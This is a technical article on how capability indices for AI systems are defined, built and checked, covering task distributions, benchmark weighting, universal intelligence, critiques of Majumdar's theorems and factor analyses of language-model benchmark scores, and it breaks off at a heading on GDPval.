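# Capability indices for AI systems: definition, construction and verification

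## What a capability index is and what it has to declare

A capability index for AI systems is a number that summarises a system's results over many tasks by a stated rule. Companies and research groups publish such indices to compare AI models and to follow progress over several years. A consumer price index similarly turns thousands of prices into one figure, which has meaning only because the statistical office states which goods are in the basket and how much each counts. A capability index likewise has to state its tasks and their weights, because two publishers can test the same pair of models honestly and still rank them in opposite orders if they chose different tasks or weights.

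Most indices are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single benchmark is a poor measure of capability. Each benchmark covers a narrow part of what a model can do. Researchers can use it to compare two models only if both have been tested on it, which is often not the case. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Very hard benchmarks similarly fail to distinguish weak models. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model.

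*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, it divides the score gap between the first and fifth models by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. It finds high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, which on its formula means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the paper replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as a test of 100 and its standard error grows tenfold. With the real number of questions instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. It is safe to conclude that many benchmarks no longer separate the best models, but the figure of nearly half depends on the method.

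An index that draws on many benchmarks covers more than any one of them, and its publisher can replace the saturated ones, but combining the results into a single number loses detail. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, say that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

### The terms, with a real index as the example

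Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, documents its main index, the Intelligence Index, in enough detail to illustrate almost every term. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which combines nine evaluations.

A task is one piece of work together with a way to score the result. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine evaluations, each task is a chore in a simulated company. The model has to do the chore using programs such as Gmail, Salesforce or Google Sheets, and an automatic check inspects the state it leaves them in.

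The task distribution is the set of tasks that a claim is about, with a probability or weight for each. It describes the work someone cares about, whether or not test questions exist for it. In its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, Artificial Analysis applies this idea to single professions, weighting each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. Routine tasks across business software make up 35% of its index for strategy and operations and 5% of its index for law. Both indexes measure these tasks with the same benchmark, AutomationBench-AA.

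The battery is the finite set of tasks on which evaluators run the systems. The Intelligence Index's battery includes 657 office tasks, 66 tasks in a computer terminal and 3,000 knowledge questions.

A success metric turns one attempt at a task into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The terminal tasks are scored pass or fail. In AutomationBench-AA, a model scores the share of objectives it completed, unless it violated a guardrail, which is a condition that was true at the start and that the model had to keep true. A model that completes nine of ten objectives scores 0.9, or 0 if it also violates a guardrail.

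The budget is the set of limits under which the system works. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, lists computation, memory, the number of samples or episodes, clock time and calls to outside tools; money belongs on the list too. Artificial Analysis allows 50 turns for an office chore and 500 for a task in AA-Briefcase, an evaluation built on business projects that span several weeks. (A turn is one step of the model, such as a command and the reply to it.)

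The harness is the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory during a test. AA-Briefcase uses a harness named Stirrup, which gives the model a tool for running code in a closed environment without internet access. The same model may score differently with a different harness, so a result always applies to the combination of model and harness.

Normalisation converts scores from different tasks to a common scale. AA-Briefcase's headline result needs this step because it is an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis calculates from head-to-head comparisons of submissions. To include the rating in the index, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, which the company fixed at 1,000 Elo points, therefore contributes 0.25. The company chose the constants 500 and 2,000 and reserves the right to update them as models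 improve.

A part's weight is its share of the total score, and it need not be proportional to the number of tasks in that part. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, while the accuracy score on the 3,000 knowledge questions has a weight of 10%. One science task therefore counts about 64 times as much toward the total as one knowledge question does through the accuracy score.

### The general formula

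Put together, these terms give a general definition. Let μ be the declared task distribution, *B* the declared budget, and *A* the system, that is, the model in its harness. Then

$$I(A) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mu}\big[\, n_t\big(s(A,t;B)\big) \,\big]$$

The system attempts a task *t*, drawn from the distribution, within the budget. The success metric *s* gives the attempt a score, and the normalisation *n* converts that score to the common scale. The index is the expected normalised score, meaning the average over all the tasks that could have been drawn.

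Majumdar defines generality by the same expectation, and Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, uses it for the score on a battery. Both start from scores that already lie between 0 and 1, so the normalisation does not appear in their definitions. It is better to write it out, since somebody has to choose it. Majumdar concludes from the definition that claims of general ability without a stated distribution are "not false but undefined". This is correct for an index of this form, because an expectation has no value until someone specifies what the average runs over.

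In practice nobody can average over an unlimited supply of tasks. Publishers sort tasks into families, such as coding or mathematics, and give each family *k* a weight *w*, the probability that a task from the distribution belongs to it. The expectation then splits into one average per family, and the battery supplies an estimate of each:

$$\hat{I}(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \bar{x}_k(A), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

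Here *x̄* is the system's average score on the tasks of family *k* after normalisation, and *K* is the number of families. The hat over the *I* marks an estimate.

The most common way to combine the scores is a weighted average. Majumdar also defines a stricter quantity, the highest score that a system reaches on at least, say, 90% of the tasks. Chojecki's earlier paper, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), uses a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a zero in any area makes the whole index zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a statistical model to the scores.

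### The declared quantity and its estimate

The first formula describes a quantity that nobody observes, and the second describes what evaluators compute. Evaluators can easily publish the computed value and then discuss it as if it were the unobserved quantity.

Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 coding tasks. Its score of 0.90 is exact for those tasks in that run, but it is only an estimate of how the system performs on coding tasks of that kind, because another 100 tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in its *New Report* of February 2026, a summary of its publication AI 800-3. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models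 and found pairs whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly but whose generalized accuracy did not. For those pairs, NIST could tell from the data that one model was better on the benchmark questions, but not whether it was better at that kind of question.

A second gap remains even if more questions of the same sort are added. The estimate is sound only if the battery resembles a random draw from the declared distribution, but test-makers seldom draw tasks at random. They write the tasks they are able to write and grade. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, but they come from four scenarios, so its evidence about long business projects in general rests on four examples.

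### Two invented systems

The following example illustrates the arithmetic with invented systems and numbers. Systems A and B each attempt 400 pass/fail tasks, 100 in each of four families.

| Task family (100 tasks each) | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Maths | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Office documents | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
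| Index with equal weights | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.575 |

The sum for A is 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20) = 0.600, and the sum for B is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50) = 0.575. A leads by 0.025, or 10 tasks out of 400.

The two totals don't show how the systems differ across the four families. A is excellent at coding and poor at visual puzzles, while B is middling throughout, and each is the better system in two families. Someone who wants help with office documents should pick B, even though its index is lower. The index can be correct and still rank A higher, because it measures performance on a mixture of work in which each family comes up a quarter of the time.

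### What kind of number it is

What a reader can infer from scores of 0.600 and 0.575 depends on the type of scale. A ranking scale shows only which system is more capable. On an interval scale, equal differences in score also represent equal differences in capability. A ratio scale also has a true zero, and it is the only one of the three on which it makes sense to call one system twice as capable as another.

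Published indices often have an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and it describes the scale as linear and the absolute values as meaningless by themselves. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for research and development in computer science, has an index on which the model Kimi K2.7 scores 0, which does not mean that the model has no ability. METR's time horizon does have a unit, minutes, because it expresses what a model can do as the length of a task in human working time. In the invented example, the type of scale depends on the claim. The score of 0.600 is a ratio-scale number when it reports the share of tasks solved, since 240 solved tasks are exactly twice 120, but it may support only a ranking when it is used as a measure of ability.

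Reliability and validity describe how far to trust an index. A reliable index gives nearly the same value when evaluators repeat the test or draw fresh tasks from the same distribution. Validity concerns what the value reflects. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) adopt the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the scores.

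### The five parts of a specification

A specification is the full statement of an index, including everything an outsider needs to know what the number refers to. The index's name is not enough, because even a correct value is ambiguous without the version. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave coding a 20% weight in version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, and in version 5.0.1 the weight is 25%. There is also no settled form for specifications. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a first draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026, noting that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

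For an index of the kind defined above, the publisher has to declare five things. The two-system example fills them in as follows.

1. The task distribution: four families, each with probability one quarter, and within a family every task equally likely. The publisher also has to describe the battery that stands in for this distribution, here 100 tasks per family.
2. The success metric: 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Without this line, 0.600 could equally be the average share of objectives met on tasks that the system never finished.
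3. The budget and harness: one attempt at each task, with the same limits and the same software for both systems. A real publisher would have to give the figures for time, computation and money, and name the tools.
4. The normalisation: none, because pass/fail scores already run from 0 to 1 in every family.
5. The rule of combination: the arithmetic mean of the four family averages, with a weight of 0.25 each.

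## Why general intelligence is not observed as a single number

The index defined above depends on a chosen list of tasks. A measure of general intelligence would be more convenient because it would describe the system itself, regardless of the task. Theorists have tried to define such a measure over all possible tasks, so that nobody has to choose. Psychometricians, who study tests of human ability, start from scores on ordinary tests and look for a single quantity that could explain them.

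### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known theoretical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had earlier condensed some 70 existing definitions into one sentence, which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns the sentence into mathematics:

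$$\Upsilon(A) = \sum_{e \in E} 2^{-K_U(e)}\, V_e(A)$$

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the system *A*. An environment *e* is anything the system can interact with step by step while receiving observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. The set *E* contains every environment that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the system can expect to collect in *e*.

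*K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer *U*, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million.

This has nearly the same form as the general formula for an index. Reward replaces the success metric, and the weights replace the task distribution. The weights sum to less than 1, which only affects the scale. Legg and Hutter therefore proposed a particular task distribution, in which simple environments count for more. They set no budget, so a system that needs a billion years for each move can score as high as one that answers at once.

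Nobody can compute Υ exactly. An evaluator who finds a 50-bit program for an environment knows that *K* is at most 50, but to show that no shorter program exists, the evaluator would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will. Legg and Joel Veness built an approximation in 2011 by sampling random programs in a minimal programming language called BF, but they had to choose the language.

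The choice of reference machine matters a great deal. Moving from one machine to another changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Many theorems about Kolmogorov complexity concern very long objects, for which a constant is negligible. In Υ, however, the constant appears in an exponent, so a translator of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

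In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, however foolish, some reference machine brings the policy's universal intelligence arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine has very short programs for environments in which the first departure from the policy permanently ends all reward, so following it is nearly always best. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible Υ on the reference machine it was built for, but they also proved that an AIXI built for a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective.

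Their machines are contrived, but researchers have no agreed definition of a natural reference machine to use instead. Anyone who published a value of Υ would have to declare the machine, just as the publisher of an ordinary index has to declare its weights.

### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

Weighting every possible task equally does not avoid the need to choose which tasks matter, because all systems then get the same average score when predicting answers they have not seen. David Wolpert and others proved this in the 1990s in the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose that a task assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, and that a system sees three of the answers and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 such tasks. Exactly two of them fit any three visible answers, one with 0 as the missing answer and one with 1, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. Averaged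 over all 16 tasks, every system scores 50%, the same as guessing by coin flip.

Majumdar correctly concludes that general learning ability always presupposes a structured task distribution. Some systems still learn better than others across a broad range of real tasks, because those tasks have patterns to learn. Weighting all possible tasks equally is also a choice, and an odd one, because almost all of those tasks have no pattern.

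### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet has a different objection to adding up task scores. A developer can "buy" skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a more general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks. Leaving out the averages over tasks and training histories, the core of the measure is a ratio:

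$$\text{efficiency} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty reflects how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it took in while learning. Two systems with the same priors might both reach 80% on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. An ordinary index would give them the same score, but Chollet's measure would rank the first far higher.

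Chollet's full definition expresses these quantities as lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. AI companies also seldom disclose all of a model's training data, which outsiders would need to estimate the denominator. As a usable substitute, Chollet built a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It relies on a short list of priors meant to resemble innate human knowledge, so it measures a human-like kind of generality.

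Chollet accepts that a skill score is appropriate when the task itself is the goal, as it is for a company that wants its invoices processed. Learning efficiency matters more when nobody can predict the tasks. In both cases, the evaluator has to specify the range of tasks the score covers.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they argue that an agent has it only together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. They compare this to an electrical circuit, in which a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not separately. This fits AI models well, since their scores also depend on the harness. Barack and Jaegle also conclude that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for it. Their argument does not support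 a conclusion this strong, because an evaluator can compare the success rates of two systems that attempt the same tasks with the same tools, even though the order might change in another setting.

### What Majumdar's theorems establish

Majumdar's paper, published in January 2026, addresses the question with proofs. It treats general intelligence as a yes-or-no property that a system has only relative to a task family (the set of admissible tasks), a distribution over that family, a performance measure and a budget. To have the property, the system must meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires it to reach a set score on all but a small share of the distribution. Others require that practice on some tasks helps with new ones, that the system can combine two tasks it handles separately, and that its stated confidence matches its success rate.

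One of the theorems concerns evaluators who want a guarantee that holds for every task distribution. For a finite task family, the lowest expected score over all distributions is the score on the task where the system scores lowest, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task. The guarantee therefore ignores the system's scores on all other tasks. If each family in the two-system example counts as a single task, the guaranteed score is 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B, so B now leads.

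Majumdar's fragility theorem, which is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can destroy general intelligence, has a weaker basis. The proof adds a task that the system fails to the distribution with some weight η. The system then fails on at least a share η of the tasks, and it loses breadth if η exceeds the permitted share of failures. If that share is 10%, the added task must have more than 10% of the weight, which is a considerable change.

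The margin depends on how close the system's failure rate is to the limit. If the system fails on 4% of the task distribution and the limit is 10%, at least 6% of the probability has to move from tasks it passes to tasks it fails before it loses the property. Only a system exactly at the limit can lose the property through an arbitrarily small shift. The loss is sudden partly because the property is defined by a threshold. An expected score between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.01 when 1% of the probability moves, although even small shifts can reverse a close ranking.

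Two other results have similar faults. Majumdar's theorem says that universal robustness is impossible even under definitions that tolerate some exceptions, but the proof works only if robustness allows none. The paper also derives a bound on the gap between a system's average score on its practice tasks and its expected score on new ones. The bound gets tighter as the system retains less information about the particular practice tasks. Majumdar infers that practice results are unreliable evidence of transfer when the system retains little, but the bound implies that they are then more reliable, because the two scores should be closer.

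The most far-reaching claim is the undecidability theorem, under which no computable procedure can certify general intelligence, even when the system examines itself. It rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can inspect the code of every program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. The proof uses programs that first run an arbitrary calculation and show the property only if that calculation ends. A procedure that could classify all of these programs would also solve Turing's halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

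Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to systems that respect a budget, but the theorem's proof relies on programs that can run without limit. If a system has to answer within a million steps, an evaluator can run it for a million steps and look at the answer. If there are finitely many tasks of limited length, the evaluator could in principle run them all and calculate the score exactly. For a system that makes random choices, the evaluator would have to follow every possible outcome of those choices.

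An infinite family of tasks is harder, but still manageable in principle. If each task has a finite description and the distribution is computable, some finite set of tasks accounts for 99.9% of the probability, and the evaluator can calculate the expected score to within 0.001 from those alone. It may still be undecidable whether the score is exactly at the threshold or just below it.

Even if the theorem held in full, it would only rule out a procedure that is always right about every possible system. An index requires much less than that, namely an estimate for one system with a stated margin of error. Suppose that an evaluator draws *n* tasks independently from the declared distribution and scores each between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

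$$P\big(|\hat{I}(A) - I(A)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 tasks, the estimate falls within 0.043 of the true value at least 95% of the time. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the system works, but the result applies only to the distribution from which the tasks were drawn.

Majumdar also argues that no finite set of test results can settle whether a system has the property if the method has to work for every distribution, but the last step of the proof does not follow. It compares a distribution that never includes a task the system fails with one that gives that task more than the permitted weight. If that weight is 11%, the task has a more than 99.99% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, so an evaluator can easily tell the two distributions apart. Distributions on either side of the threshold can still be too similar for any given sample to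 separate, which is a good reason to publish an estimate with a margin of error instead of a verdict.

### How factor analysis finds one number behind many

The empirical argument for a single number began in 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general ability, which he called *g*, influences all the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in human test batteries, one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ). If the scores of AI models also rise and fall together, one number might summarise them without losing much information.

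Factor analysis tests this idea. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst standardises every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. If all the correlations are positive, psychometricians call this a positive manifold.

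The analyst then assumes a model of where the scores come from. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets it out for any number of factors. With a single factor it reads:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + u_{ij}$$

The standardised score *z* of model *i* on benchmark *j* is the sum of two parts. The first is the model's unobserved general factor *g* multiplied by the benchmark's loading λ, which measures how strongly the score depends on *g*. The second, *u*, is everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. If the *u* terms are uncorrelated with one another and with *g*, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

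Suppose three benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A single common factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduces them exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three benchmarks, or about 65% on average.

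With more benchmarks, one factor rarely fits all the correlations perfectly, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. A common method is parallel analysis, which compares the table with random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors stronger than chance would produce.

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, without separating out the variance specific to each benchmark, so its percentages are higher. For the three benchmarks above, the first principal component captures 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor, although both are calculated from the same correlations.

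### What researchers found in language models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an influential analysis in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They first tried to sort the tests into abilities from a theory of human cognition, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit. A statistical model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading did fit. In their article's title, they ask whether the general factor indicates intelligence or achievement, meaning skills the AI models have already acquired.

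Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed Artificial Analysis's published results for 156 models. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Kearns analysed 19 groups of questions from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and Krakauer used well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

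| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, structure specified in advance | 66% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, five factors | 72% of the variance the factors explain |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | 90% of all variance |

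The pattern is strong enough to take seriously, and it appears in both large and small samples. But the percentages do not show that AI models are more "general" than people, or that Krakauer's models are more general than those of Ilić and Gignac. The methods differ, and Kearns's figure leaves out the variance that no factor explains. Kearns also reports an exception to the pattern. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and identified three separate factors, the largest of which accounted for only 33% of the variance that the factors explained. Their statistical model fitted poorly, possibly because the sample was small.

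### How the factor depends on the models

A general factor describes differences between the models in a sample, so it depends on how those models differ, including in size. Kearns finds that a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values it learns in training), accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. The average correlation between scores on different groups of questions falls from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removes the part of each score that size predicts. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

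Size explains a large part of the factor, but a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. The link to size also does not mean that the factor isn't real, because if larger models are better at most things, size is one cause of a general advantage.

Kearns's results also suggest that a single factor dominated partly because of the scale used for the scores. In a second analysis, Kearns converted the scores to a scale that assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score. Without any information about size, the three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the explained variance, almost the same as when the analysis included size. The change of scale was therefore enough to split the dominant factor. Analysts can also redistribute variance among several factors without changing how well they fit the data, a step called rotation, so each factor's share is partly a matter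 of convention.

Release dates have a similar effect to size. Later models tend to be better at everything, which produces correlations even between unrelated skills, just as shoe size and reading ability are correlated among children of different ages. When Krakauer removes a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share falls from 90% to 77%, so a strong common dimension remains after this adjustment for release date.

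Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component captures 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer links this decline to the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer.

Four models cannot support that interpretation, as Krakauer acknowledges. A table of four standardised rows has at most three independent dimensions, so the first component must capture at least a third of the variance whatever the data. The evidence for a second factor in the earliest period, which has only three models, comes from a scaling error. Krakauer counts a component as a factor if its eigenvalue (the variance it carries) is above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. The paper's formula standardises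 the scores using the full number of models but then divides by one fewer, which makes every eigenvalue too large by half with three models and by a third with four. Correcting this lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83 in the earliest period, which is below the threshold, and from 1.88 to 1.41 in the latest, which is still above it.

Correlations between benchmarks can also weaken because the selected models are similar in ability, even without any specialisation. Suppose that two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on general ability, so that their correlation is 0.81. If only strong models are kept, and the variance of general ability falls to a tenth of what it was while the variance specific to each benchmark stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.30. Each benchmark still depends on ability exactly as it did before. Krakauer's latest group consists of recent, strong models.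 In a growing sample that combines old and new models, the first component still captures 93% of the variance in the final sample.

Krakauer cites as further evidence that most correlations turn negative once the first component is removed, with the correlations among five benchmarks averaging −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average, because the remaining correlations must average −0.25 when five benchmarks contribute equally to the component and have equal variance left over. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do school arithmetic and programming, which may reflect two narrower groups of skills.

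### Thomson's model of overlapping skills

Even a stable general factor need not correspond to a general ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the regularity can arise without such a capacity.

In Thomson's model, the mind contains a large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because some elements contribute to both. Let test *j* use a fraction *p* of all the elements, and let every element contribute equally. The expected overlap between tests *j* and *k* is then the product of their fractions, and the correlation is approximately

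$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j\, p_k}{\sqrt{p_j\, p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

This correlation has the same form as the product of two loadings. For example, if three tests use 810, 640 and 490 of 1,000 elements, the first two share about 518, which gives a correlation of 518 / √(810 × 640), or 0.72. The other correlations are 0.63 and 0.56. These match the figures in the factor analysis example, even though the elements are unrelated and none of them is a general ability.

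For a language model, the elements might be understanding an instruction, doing a sum, recalling a fact or keeping to a required format. A common cause and overlapping skills explain the correlations equally well, so a larger sample of models would not help us tell which is correct. This is true even if the elements are not fully independent.

The studies in the table are observational, and Kearns says that such data do not establish what causes the scores. Experiments could help distinguish a common cause from Thomson's model. If a developer improved one group of skills by training, and the training acted on a common cause, scores should rise on all tests in proportion to their loadings, whereas Thomson's model predicts gains only on tests that use the trained skills.

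### How the factor depends on the tests

Under both explanations, the choice of tests matters. In the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, one factor accounts for 75% of the variance, equivalent to 7.5 benchmarks out of 10. For the same models, adding one test unrelated to the others would have lowered the share to 7.5 out of 11, or 68%. Adding five such tests, also unrelated to each other, would have lowered it to 50%.

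Haznitrama and colleagues found a test that comes close to this. They gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing figure in a pattern. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. Neither correlation is precise, because the sample was small and the second correlation used only six models. Still, the results suggest that the usual benchmarks can miss a kind of visual reasoning, and that they agree closely partly because they test similar things. Haznitrama and colleagues regard the single factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

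Developers and test-makers may strengthen that agreement. Krakauer points out that laboratories train models with known benchmarks in mind, and test-makers design new benchmarks with existing models in mind. Neither the models nor the tests are a random sample from a wider population.

A general factor depends on the models and tests used to compute it. It can summarize those models' scores very efficiently and may predict a model's missing score on a similar benchmark quite well, though more varied tests may require several dimensions. It gives little reason to expect the same ranking on tests of other skills, or equally strong correlations between test scores among models that are all large, recent and nearly equal. Anyone who calls the factor "general intelligence" has to state which models and tests produced it.

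## Choosing and weighting the tasks

Since no test measures general intelligence directly, a publisher has to decide which tasks an index covers. Pollsters face a similar problem when they estimate a country's opinions from a thousand interviews. They decide what claim they want to make before they choose a sample, and their methods carry over to capability indices with few changes.

### From a claim to a battery

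Suppose a company wants to know what share of next year's customer requests an AI system could resolve. Those requests are the population of tasks. Nobody has a list of them yet, but the company has a log of the 50,000 requests it received last year. Statisticians call a list like this a sampling frame. The log is a proxy for the population, since next year's requests will be somewhat different.

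The company sorts the log into families and finds that 60% of requests concern logins, 30% concern bills and 10% concern technical faults. It then draws 100 requests at random from each family and runs the system on them. A plain random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 technical faults, too few to measure that family well. The index weights each family's result by its share of the log. If the system resolves 95% of the login requests, 80% of the billing requests and 40% of the faults, the index is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85. A plain average of the three families would give 0.72, because technical faults would have a weight of one third instead of 10%.

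Weights can correct for a family with too many or too few tasks in the battery, but not for a family with none. If the company leaves out phone calls because they are hard to replay, its index covers only written requests, whatever weights it uses.

No log exists for a broader claim, such as one about office work in general, so evaluators rely on lists compiled for another purpose. They often use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The job categories of freelance marketplaces and records of what people ask chatbots can also serve as frames.

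### What happens without a frame

Publishers often start instead with the benchmarks that already exist and average the results. Those benchmarks are a convenience sample, like a poll of passers-by. Each field's weight then depends on how many benchmarks it has. Programming has many, partly because computers can check code automatically.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, listed benchmarks in common use after reading the release notes of seven AI developers. Seven of the 19 benchmarks test programming or database queries, so an equal average of all 19 would give this kind of work a weight of 37%. That weight might suit a software company, but it would be an accident of which benchmarks are common. Miller and Tang also sorted real uses of chatbots into six groups, including summarising texts and reviewing a user's work, and selected a suitable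 benchmark for only four of them. An index built from those benchmarks would give the other two groups zero weight.

### Artificial Analysis's occupational indexes

Artificial Analysis starts from the work instead when it weights its six occupational indexes by frequency, using a classification of work activities similar to O*NET. The Legal Index has these components:

| Capability | Benchmark | Weight |
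|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge | AA-Omniscience | 30% |
| Work on longer projects | AA-Briefcase | 25% |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | 15% |
| Not inventing cases or statutes | AA-Omniscience | 15% |
| Reading long documents | GDP.pdf | 10% |
| Using business software | AutomationBench-AA | 5% |

The weights are public, so a law firm that disagrees with them can calculate its own total. Activity counts cannot have produced all of the weights. Not inventing cases, for example, is a quality of good legal work and can't be counted as an activity, so someone must have judged that it deserves 15%. Every weight in the six indexes is also a multiple of 5%, which suggests rounding or judgement.

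The indexes share most of their benchmarks, with AA-Briefcase in all six and HLE-Diamond in five, so some benchmarks fit a field only loosely. For example, the Legal Index includes customer support and operations tasks from AutomationBench-AA. Law firms have such tasks, but they are not legal work. The Legal Index therefore gives lawyers a more relevant mix of existing tests than a general index would, but it is not a sample of the work they do.

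### GDPval

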